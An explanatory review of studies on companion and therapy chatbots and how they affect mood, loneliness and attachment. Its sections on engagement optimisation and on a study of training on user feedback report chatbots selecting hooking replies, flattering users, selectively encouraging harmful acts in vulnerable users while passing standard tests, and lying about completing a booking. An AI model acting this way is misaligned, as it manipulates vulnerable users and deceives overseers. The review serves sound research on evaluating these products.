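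That is a large difference, but the study's design means other explanations are possible. Heffner and colleagues say they chose topics at random, but they don't say they assigned people to the chatbot or the journal at random. The groups also look too different to have come from random assignment. The chatbot group was 43% women with an average age of 45, while the journaling group was 62% women with an average age of 37. The adjustments account for those differences, but not for any that weren't measured. The first messages to the chatbot closely resembled the journal entries in length, tone and content, which is somewhat reassuring.

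The timing of the ratings is a more serious problem. Journal writers rated their happiness about a minute after being told to recall being deeply hurt, when they probably felt worst. Chatbot users rated theirs after about five minutes, and some of the hurt might have faded by then whatever they were doing. Chatbot users also didn't rate their happiness just before each conversation, so the study shows that they were happier than journal writers, which is a weaker claim than the word "increasing" in its title implies.

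### Sentiment prediction error

Heffner and colleagues explain the result using prediction error, an idea from research on rewards. A prediction error is the gap between what someone expected and what they got. In earlier experiments, people's happiness from minute to minute rose and fell with their recent prediction errors. To apply this to conversation, the researchers had a separate copy of GPT-4 score the tone of each message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The sentiment prediction error is the difference between a message's expected tone and its actual tone.

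The calculation uses the participant's own messages rather than the chatbot's replies, so it also works for journal writers, who get no replies. The expected tone of the first message is 5, the neutral midpoint. The expected tone of every later message is the first message's score.

Suppose Ana writes about a quarrel with her sister. Her opening message scores 2, a middle message scores 4 and her last scores 6.

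- First error: 2 − 5 = −3
- Middle error: 4 − 2 = +2
- Last error: 6 − 2 = +4

The model multiplies these errors by weights of 2.20, 0.55 and 0.97, and adds the results. Ana's total is −6.6 + 1.1 + 3.9, or about −1.6. A journal writer who opened in the same tone and stopped there would have a total of −6.6. If the weights are points on the happiness scale, the model predicts that Ana will end up five points happier than the journal writer. The first and last messages have the largest weights, and the evidence for the middle weight is weak.

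Heffner and colleagues fitted the model to chatbot users only, yet it also predicted journal writers' average happiness fairly well (a correlation of 0.47). But they did not ask participants what tone they expected. The model captures how gloomy people's tone was at the start and how much it then rose, and it is not very surprising that people whose tone was brighter at the end reported being happier.

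The brighter tone may come from GPT-4, which partly mirrored its users but was almost always a little more positive. On the fitted line, a user whose messages averaged 2 got replies averaging about 5, while a user at 8 got replies at about 8.6. A reply slightly more positive than the user's mood acknowledges the trouble and leaves room for the mood to improve. Each side's tone predicted the tone of the other's next message equally strongly. The chatbot's influence was greater on negative topics, where it accounted for 69% of the explained variation in the user's tone, compared with 46% on positive topics.

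Some of this drift would probably happen with any listener. Someone told to describe a time of despair starts near the bottom of the scale, so their tone has little room to fall. Users' tone also became slightly less positive on positive topics, as one would expect if people who start near either extreme tend to move towards the middle. An experiment that randomly varied the chatbot's tone would separate the effect of that tone from this tendency.

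### Chatbots built for therapy

Trials of therapeutic chatbots last longer and measure symptoms, which are a better guide to welfare than a mood rating. According to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, students in the first such trial who used Woebot for two weeks improved more on depression than students who only received information (d of about 0.44), but no more on anxiety. Later trials of similar chatbots also found short-term reductions in depression, but mixed results for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combines ten studies with 1,301 participants and estimates the effect on depression at 0.40, though results varied a good deal between studies. The effect on anxiety, from eight studies, was close to zero.

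Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, was the first therapy chatbot based on generative AI to go through a clinical trial. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) studied 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks and the rest joined a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. The effects were strong, with effect sizes of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. Dartmouth also reports, in *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), that users trusted Therabot about as much as they would a human professional.

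The trial is stronger evidence for Therabot than for chatbots in general. Staff supervised the conversations and could step in, which no companion app offers. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes the researchers as saying that companion chatbots can be highly engaging but have no training or evaluation for treating clinical-level symptoms. Because the control group was on a waiting list, the trial can't separate the effect of the therapeutic design from the benefit of having something attentive to talk to every day.

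In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to nine sessions with a therapy app over three weeks, nine conversations with ordinary ChatGPT, or neither. On one depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups did better than the group that used neither, with effects of 0.47 and 0.44. On a second depression questionnaire, and on anxiety and well-being, neither chatbot had a reliable effect. The therapy app did no better than ChatGPT on any measure. Without the ChatGPT group, the trial would have looked like evidence for the app's particular method. But the researchers planned this pilot to detect only very large effects, and just 39% of the app group finished all their sessions, so the trial may have missed a modest advantage for the app.

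*MEM-STRESS*, a field study from November 2026, had a similar result. It compared a control chatbot with a stress-management chatbot that used data from a wearable device. People's moods were calmer and more pleasant after talking to either one, possibly because both offered guided reflection and brief exercises from dialectical behaviour therapy.

### How these experiments mislead

Participants can usually guess what the researchers hope to find. Someone who reports her loneliness, chats with a caring character for 15 minutes and then sees the same questions again knows that the researchers hope she will report less loneliness. Psychologists call the resulting bias a demand effect. De Freitas and colleagues tried to reduce it by running one experiment with no loneliness questions beforehand. The companion group still reported less loneliness than the users of the limited chatbot (25.6 against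 36.9). Repeated questions are therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although participants can still infer the study's purpose in other ways when the chatbot is caring. A better safeguard is a comparison chatbot that seems equally promising to participants, as in *MEM-STRESS*.

Novelty can also lift people's mood for a while. De Freitas and colleagues had several hundred people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only answered questions about loneliness. Loneliness fell most sharply in the first session. The drops over the next six days were smaller but steady, so novelty explains only part of the relief, at least within a week.

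Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. People often download a comfort app or join a depression trial at a low point, and many would feel better a month later anyway. In the Therabot trial, the waiting-list group improved more than two-fifths as much as the Therabot group. A company that surveyed new customers twice without a control group would attribute all of the change to its app. Random assignment solves this problem because the control group regresses too.

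Even an experiment with a control group can be biased when people drop out. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group. If people who disliked the chatbot were the most likely to quit, the average among those who stayed would make it look better than it was. The researchers repeated their analysis with the dropouts included and got similar results.

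A drawback of random assignment is that it ignores what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned the partner at random and told them which it was. After five minutes of texting, people rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had preferred the AI. An average over all participants therefore understates how much people who want a chatbot like it, and overstates how much it would comfort someone who wanted a person and couldn't find one.

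### What a better mood says about welfare

Feeling better after a conversation is a benefit in itself, and the relief is real even if software produced it. It may matter a lot to someone who is panicking at three in the morning. The evidence that chatbots can provide this relief is reasonably good, especially for warm chatbots and for people who are upset.

But most of these measurements come within minutes of the conversation, and the relief may not build up. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, loneliness fell by about 6 points during a session, but it declined no faster from day to day than in the control group. De Freitas now describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable". Kirk and colleagues also found that the mood boost from each conversation faded over their four-week trial.

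A two-week experiment at the University of British Columbia distinguishes immediate effects from lasting ones. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Ruo-Ning Li (2025) assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, text a supportive chatbot or write a brief journal entry every day. Students in both texting groups felt less negative straight after texting, as PsyPost reports. But by the end, loneliness had fallen by around 9% among those who texted a student and around 2% among those who texted the chatbot, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), and one sentence of journaling a day did as well as the chatbot. De Freitas objects that the student pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. These are fair reasons to doubt the size of the human advantage, but they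 aren't evidence that the chatbot users' daily relief lasted.

A better mood also doesn't show that someone is free of dependence. Tom, in the invented case above, opens his app because it has calmed him before, and each time it works, he has another reason to open it again. A mood rating taken after each session would count all of those visits as benefits.

A conversation can also improve someone's mood without helping them, as when a sycophantic reply cheers them up by endorsing a mistake. Heffner and colleagues point out that a chatbot that steers towards the positive might distract people from working through a problem, whereas cognitive behavioural therapy sets homework that patients may not enjoy. An assessor can't tell comfort from avoidance using mood ratings alone, and also needs to know what happened in the person's life afterwards. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*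 (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a 28-day trial in which French adults rated their personal conversations with a chatbot as pleasant, but ended the month lonelier than adults who had carried on as usual.

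## How to test what weeks of use do to people

Researchers can test the effect of one conversation in an hour-long experiment, but the effect of a month of conversations is harder to isolate because other events, such as exams, break-ups and new jobs, also affect people during that time. Researchers deal with this in two ways. In a longitudinal trial, they randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to either a chatbot or some other activity, and follow all the groups over the same weeks. In a panel study, they survey people repeatedly without intervening in their lives.

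A trial is much better than a panel at showing what caused a change, but its participants mostly use the chatbot for as long as the researchers ask, usually a few minutes a day. A panel can follow people who chose a chatbot themselves and use it for hours, although it is then hard to tell whether the chatbot changed them.

### Setting the dose with a steering vector

The most informative trials so far are by Kirk and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute. They wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot encourages users to form a relationship with it, without changing anything else about it. To do this, they used a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations. They didn't use written instructions because users can override them, for instance by asking the chatbot to stop being so friendly.

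A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works on. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which software adds to the activations at one layer. Kirk and colleagues made and used steering vectors in their research.

1. They had three language models write thousands of imagined situations, each with two possible replies. One reply showed relationship-seeking behaviour, including humour, and the other avoided it. After filtering, they had about 16,000 pairs of replies.
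2. They searched for a list of numbers that made the relationship-seeking replies more likely when they added it at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. The same list had to make those replies less likely when they subtracted it. The model's own settings stayed fixed throughout.
3. During each conversation, the software multiplied the finished vector by a dose, written λ, and added the result to the activations.

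If the activations are h and the vector is v, the model continues from h + λv, where λ is the dose. In a simplified example with only three numbers in each, h is (0.8, −0.2, 0.5) and v is (0.3, 0.1, −0.4). At a dose of 0.5 the model continues from (0.95, −0.15, 0.3), and at −0.5 from (0.65, −0.25, 0.7).

The trials used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At −1 the chatbot was formal and distant, at 0 it was ordinary Llama, and at 1 it was at its most sociable. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the chatbot as steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, while its replies remained about as coherent. When simulated users demanded a change of manner, models steered with the vector shifted by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, while models given written instructions shifted by about 4.

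The vector also raised the model's score on a test of sycophancy, from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trials used a narrower range of doses, but their warmer chatbots were probably also more flattering, so some of the effects below may come from flattery.

### Two trials with different amounts of exposure

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned each person's dose, whether they discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% finished, at similar rates in every group. The researchers paid them by the hour with bonuses for completed weeks, so the low dropout doesn't show that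 people would have returned unpaid.

In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and then no further contact with the study's chatbot for a month. They too were randomly assigned a dose and topic. Both trials drew on the same pool of volunteers, but people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other. Differences between doses or topics within a trial are therefore good evidence of cause, while differences between one session and a month of use are only suggestive.

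Most of the results compare the two positive doses (the warm chatbots) with the two negative ones (the cold chatbots). All ratings below use a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome over the month | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.34 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
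| Reliance on it between sessions | +2.71 |
| Comfort in confiding in it | +2.47 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Positive mood around a conversation | +2.53 |

The average ratings for appeal don't show that the warm chatbots' advantage shrank with use. In the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because the warm chatbots lost about 0.17 points per session and the cold ones gained about 0.19. A company that chose between the two after a single session would overestimate how much its customers will prefer the warm one a month later. Developers commonly train models on this kind of short-term preference.

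The results for attachment were different. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week in every group, and somewhat faster with warm chatbots. Participants who had talked to a warm chatbot for a month were also more inclined to seek AI companionship afterwards, whereas a single session with one made no detectable difference a month later. The researchers suspect a cycle in which using such a chatbot creates demand for it, which leads to more use. The randomised evidence supports the first step, but the researchers measured participants' intentions and did not check whether they acted on them.

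A dose of 0.5 produced the most appeal, attachment and future demand. Kirk and colleagues also had a language model score 100 commercial and open models released from 2023 to 2025. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already on the warm side and not far from the dose with the greatest effect.

### The goodbye test

At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down. Participants could say goodbye to their chatbot in unpaid time or leave at once, and 44 per cent said goodbye.

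The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session (an odds ratio of 2.02). The share of people who said goodbye rose by a smaller factor. If 44% of people say goodbye after a month, the odds are 0.44 ÷ 0.56, or 0.79. Dividing by 2.02 gives odds of 0.39 after one session, which corresponds to about 28% of people. This is also one of the comparisons without random assignment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

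In the month-long trial, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to a warm chatbot than to a cold one. Goodbyes were most common at the moderately warm level, but also fairly common at the coldest. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other levels of warmth. Some people seem to have wanted a warmer farewell than the chatbot gave them.

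### Better moods but no better health

Warm chatbots put people in a slightly better mood than cold ones, by 2.53 points on average, and this advantage also shrank over the month. To measure lasting effects, the researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into an emotional health score and a social health score. After four weeks, users of warm and cold chatbots differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health.

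These null results are unusually precise. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05, so the trial rules out all but a tiny difference between the groups. It does not show that chatbots in general have no effect, because both groups used one.

People who discussed their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A random person from the politics group would be healthier than a random person from the feelings group about 52% of the time. To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one session. Emotional health was about the same after a month of emotional conversations, and 0.09 standard deviations better after a month of political ones. They suggest that people who discussed their feelings missed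 a benefit more than they were harmed. That interpretation depends on a comparison between trials, and it would be surprising if discussing politics with a language model improved people's mental health.

Memory had almost no effect on appeal, attachment or health, even though participants easily noticed it. It did move people about 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend. Warm chatbots without memory also seemed to remember people better than cold ones did, which suggests that people can mistake warmth for memory.

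After a month, users of warm chatbots also rated AI systems 11 points higher on how conscious they seem and about 5 points higher on whether they really are conscious and can feel. Most participants still thought AI systems are not conscious.

### From an odds ratio to a number needed to harm

The possible warning sign of dependence, wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, appeared in 23.0% of Kirk and colleagues' participants. The odds of this pattern were 1.28 times as high with warm chatbots as with cold ones. The researchers converted this into a number needed to harm of 23, meaning that 23 people must use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one for one more person to show the pattern. (That both figures are 23 is a coincidence.)

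The calculation requires the rate among users of cold chatbots. If the overall rate was 23.0%, the rate must have been a little lower in the cold group and a little higher in the warm group. A cold-group rate of 21% is consistent with this.

1. Turn the rate into odds: 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 0.266.
2. Multiply by the odds ratio: 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340.
3. Turn the new odds back into a rate: 0.340 ÷ 1.340 = 0.254, or 25.4%.
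4. Subtract the rates: 25.4% − 21% = 4.4 percentage points.
5. Divide 1 by the difference: 1 ÷ 0.044 = about 23.

The number needed to harm depends on the base rate as well as the odds ratio. If only 2% of cold-chatbot users showed the pattern, the same odds ratio would give a number needed to harm of about 180. An odds ratio without a base rate therefore doesn't show how many people are affected.

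The estimate of 23 for the number needed to harm is also imprecise. Kirk and colleagues tested only for an increase and got a p-value of 0.025, which implies a 95% range for the odds ratio of about 1.0 to 1.6. The number needed to harm could therefore be as low as 11, or there could be no effect. The evidence is stronger when people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot are compared with people who had political conversations with a cold one. In that comparison, the odds ratio was 1.70 and the number needed to harm was 11.

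"Harm" is the standard word in epidemiology, but it is too strong for a pattern of ratings. It would be wrong to write in a complaint that a warm chatbot harms one user in 23.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI describe a 28-day trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). Participants used the chatbot daily and exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

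The experiment detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

Many accounts of this trial give different findings because they rely on the first version of the paper, released in March 2025 as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. It reported that voice chatbots at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but that the advantage faded among heavy users. Both versions describe the same 981 people, so the difference comes from the analysis.

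There are two good reasons to prefer the later reading. A result that depends on how heavily people used the chatbot is fragile because participants chose how much to use it. The design also creates many chances for a false positive. Three modes give three pairs to compare and three kinds of conversation give another three, which makes 24 comparisons across four outcomes. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant even if nothing had any effect. The trial is therefore not good evidence that voice protects users or endangers them.

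Critics of chatbots most often quote the finding that links heavy use to loneliness, but that finding does not rest on random assignment. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the mode and the kind of conversation, while participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have talked more (reverse causation). Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but it doesn't account for later events. For example, a participant whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to the chatbot every evening in the third and report more loneliness in the fourth, both because of the break-up.

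The trial also had no group without a chatbot. If all nine conditions had made people lonelier, or less lonely, by the same amount, comparing them would not have revealed the effect.

### How small an effect a trial can detect

A trial that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With two groups of n people each, the smallest effect a trial can detect with 80% power is about 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power.

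Fang and colleagues split 981 people across three modes, or 327 per mode. Since √(2 ÷ 327) is 0.078, the smallest effect they could reliably detect was 2.8 × 0.078, or about 0.22 standard deviations. That is a small effect by convention, but effects on a whole population are often smaller. If voice changed loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, a trial would need about 1,570 people per mode to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For a comparison between two of the nine individual conditions, with about 109 people each, the smallest reliably detectable effect rises to 0.38.

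Adjusting for each person's starting score lets a trial detect smaller differences, because much of the variation between people at the end was there at the beginning. By the simple formula, Kirk and colleagues could detect a difference of about 0.15 between warm and cold chatbots, but their confidence interval after adjustment implies about 0.07. The MIT and OpenAI trial may likewise have been able to detect a difference smaller than 0.22. Its null result is decent evidence against a large difference between voice and text, but weak evidence against a small one.

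### Comparing a companion with something else

A few trials include people who had no chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 American adults either to talk to Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Word games are a sensible comparison because both groups typed alone on a screen, in a product with rewards and advertisements. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and both groups averaged 6.6 days of use a week.

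Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health, or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. But with about 78 people per group, the trial had 80% power only for effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or larger, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

The groups did differ in their desire for company. On days 7 and 14, the Replika group agreed more with statements such as "I want or need company right now" (about 1.95 on a five-point scale, against about 1.5 for the word-game group). This might mean that the chatbot made people more interested in company, or that it left them feeling they lacked it. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant.

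Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a pattern within the Replika group. People who wanted company at the start saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships. In a statistical model, seeing the chatbot as humanlike accounted for a little over half of the link between wanting company and reporting an effect. The researchers didn't randomly assign these perceptions, and people reported them in the same surveys as the effect, so someone who enjoyed Replika might have rated both highly for that reason.

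The abstract calls the pattern a possible "cause for concern", but the people who saw Replika as most humanlike mostly reported that it had helped their relationships (a correlation of 0.71 on day 21). They scored no differently from anyone else on the separate social health scale.

In the two-week trial described earlier, Li compared a supportive chatbot with a stronger alternative, texting a fellow student. Loneliness fell more among the students who texted a person, even though the chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students were more likely to respond in kind to a person, and that Li suspects people need to give support as well as receive it. Students with a human partner were also the most likely to keep texting after the study ended.

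The result shows that a chatbot can be worse than an available alternative without being harmful. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, points out that students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot companion might help someone more isolated, such as an elderly person. Most people who download a companion app also don't have a fellow student who has agreed to text them every day.

### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

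Researchers can test for reverse causation with a panel study by looking at which change comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys, given four months apart, and 979 answered all of them. Between 26% and 30% had recently used a chatbot socially, which included seeking company and asking for advice on life decisions.

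People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next. Increased use was also followed by increased isolation. So reverse causation appears to be real, but it may not fully explain the link between chatbot use and isolation.

When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still used chatbots more later, but use no longer significantly predicted a loss of connection. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that the broad measure reflects a stable view of oneself, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly alter, while feelings of isolation change more easily.

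Earlier loneliness could also explain the result. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question, which is imprecise, so adjusting for people's earlier answers removes only part of the effect of their earlier loneliness. The remainder can make chatbot use look like a cause. They also asked about events such as break-ups and moves, which did not explain the increases in chatbot use, but no survey can cover every misfortune that might occur in four months. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

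To study how chatbot use might affect well-being, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Their study, *Living with AI Companions*, was released in September 2026. A quarter of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI. People who used it intensively at the start tended to use it intensively a year later too, and more for companionship. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers conclude that chatbots may displace human company.

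The effect is very small. A person one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations from spending less time with others.

The direction of cause is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only at the second survey, alongside current chatbot use. The data would look the same if someone spent more evenings on Character.AI because their friends had moved away. Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later.

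63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the survey platform. Heavy users and people with high well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for these differences statistically, but the correction works only for characteristics they measured or modelled correctly.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because trials compare chatbots with different alternatives. A companion chatbot made no detectable difference to loneliness or social health over two to four weeks when compared with word games, a one-sentence journal or a colder chatbot, but it did worse than a willing human partner. Two trials that compared a chatbot with carrying on as usual had opposite results. In the French trial described above, people who had personal conversations with a chatbot ended the month lonelier. In a six-week trial that De Freitas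 reviews, students with a wellness companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without one. Both findings may be correct, since the second chatbot was built to improve well-being.

The studies also differ in who uses the chatbot and how much. Trials recruit volunteers, many of whom had no wish for a companion, and typically ask them to use the chatbot for five to ten minutes a day. Lawsuits and complaints tend to concern people who sought out a chatbot and used it for hours. We can infer little about these people from a null result at ten minutes a day. The panels do include them, but the effects of loneliness, amount of use and life events are hard to separate in panel data.

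A study's conclusion also depends on which outcomes it measures. Kirk and colleagues would have reported a success if they had measured only how engaging the chatbot was in the first session, a cause for concern if they had measured only separation distress, and no effect if they had measured only emotional health. These results are compatible, because people can grow attached to something that neither improves nor damages their emotional health within a month.

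On current evidence, a few weeks of light use probably doesn't much change the average adult's loneliness or mental health, and a warmer chatbot makes people somewhat more attached without making them healthier. It is unclear whether heavy use makes people lonelier. Heavy use is consistently associated with loneliness, but much of that association could arise because lonely people turn to chatbots. Researchers could not ethically assign people to spend four hours a day with a companion chatbot, but they could recruit people who already do, ask a randomly chosen half to cut down for a month, and see whether those people become less lonely or just miss the chatbot.

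## How to find what in a product causes attachment

A companion chatbot combines a language model, a persona, a memory, notifications and a price plan, and users experience them all at once. Kirk and colleagues could isolate the effect of warmth because they controlled the model and held everything else fixed. Someone assessing a commercial product rarely has that control. They can start with the goal the company uses to train the model or select its replies, since that goal shapes every conversation. They can then test the replies when the user and the company want different things, such as when the user is trying to leave.

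### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Engagement optimisation means training or selecting replies so that users talk longer or return more often. Microsoft did this with XiaoIce, which it launched in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the chatbot's main measure of success as conversation turns per session, the average number of exchanges per conversation. XiaoIce averaged 23. At each turn the software chose a skill, such as chatting, comforting or recommending a song, and then a reply, to maximise the expected number of turns.

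The developers averaged this number over one to six months because a short-term count is misleading. A chatbot that keeps answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen today's conversation, since the user tries again, but few people come back afterward. A chatbot that quickly books a concert ticket ends the conversation sooner but gives the user a reason to return.

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published a more direct method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023).

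1. The company collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and recorded whether the user carried on afterwards.
2. It labelled the last reply or two before a user left as failures and all earlier replies as successes. Nobody judged whether a reply was helpful or true.
3. It trained a second, smaller model on these labels to predict how likely a user is to continue after a given reply. Engineers call this a reward model.
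4. When a user sends a message, the chatbot writes several candidate replies, usually four. The reward model scores them, and the app sends the one with the highest score.

In tests on the company's own users, adding a reward model to the chatbot made conversations up to 70% longer. A 30-day test on new users compared reward models that predicted different things. All changes are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

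| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would have kept 13. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 points, so the difference between 24.7% and 30.3% could be due to chance.

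In the first two rows, replies chosen to avoid rejection barely lengthened conversations, yet they raised retention about twice as much as replies chosen to prolong the conversation. Some of the retained users probably came back because they liked the replies better. The company didn't measure attachment, loneliness or health, so we can't tell from its figures how many of the people it retained were satisfied and how many were dependent.

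### When the more engaging reply wins

Most companies would say they care about usefulness as well as engagement. An invented example shows that even a small weight on engagement can change what a user sees.

A woman tells a chatbot at midnight that she can't sleep because she has a job interview in the morning. The chatbot generates two possible replies. In reply A, it suggests that she write down her main points, set an alarm and put the phone away. In reply B, it tells her "I've been thinking about you all day" and asks what frightens her most about the interview. On a scale from 0 to 1, A scores 0.80 for usefulness and B scores 0.60. The chance that she will answer is 0.35 for A and 0.85 for B.

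Suppose the software gives engagement a weight of w and usefulness the remaining weight.

Score = (1 − w) × usefulness + w × chance of an answer

| Weight on engagement (w) | Score of A | Score of B | Reply sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.65 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.665 | 0.675 | B |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.85 | B |

Reply A scores 0.20 higher than B on usefulness and 0.50 lower on engagement. Their total scores are equal when 0.20 × (1 − w) = 0.50 × w, which gives w = 0.20 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.29. So a company could weight usefulness more than twice as heavily as engagement and still send B. When two replies are almost equally useful, a tiny weight on engagement is enough to decide between them.

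Chai's selection step corresponds to a weight of 1, although it could choose only among replies the chatbot had already written. This limit matters less when the chatbot writes more candidates. If one reply in ten contains a hook like B's, and a hook always gets the highest score, choosing from four candidates puts a hook in 34% of replies (1 − 0.9⁴), and choosing from 16 puts one in 81%. The underlying model is the same in both cases, so an assessor who tests only the model would miss most of the effect.

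### Training on users' approval

Companies can also train a model on explicit feedback, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply. This seems safer than rewarding time spent, because users are at least stating an opinion. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a small open model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. They trained the small model on the ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process.

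In one scenario, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. When all of them approved of encouragement, the chatbot soon encouraged them. The researchers then made only 2% of users respond this way, while the rest approved of sound advice. After training, the chatbot encouraged the 2% and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

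Nobody instructed the model to look for vulnerable people, but training favoured different replies for the two groups because a single style would have lost approval from one of them. The model could tell the groups apart because each conversation came with background about the user, which for the susceptible group hinted at gullibility or overdependence on the therapist. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced those hints with other differences. A commercial chatbot's memory contains the same kind of background about its users.

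Standard tests didn't reveal the problem when 2% of users were susceptible: the trained model scored the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out bad conversations worked better in some scenarios. In another, where a booking tool kept failing, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying that it had made the booking, but the chatbot then began talking users out of booking.

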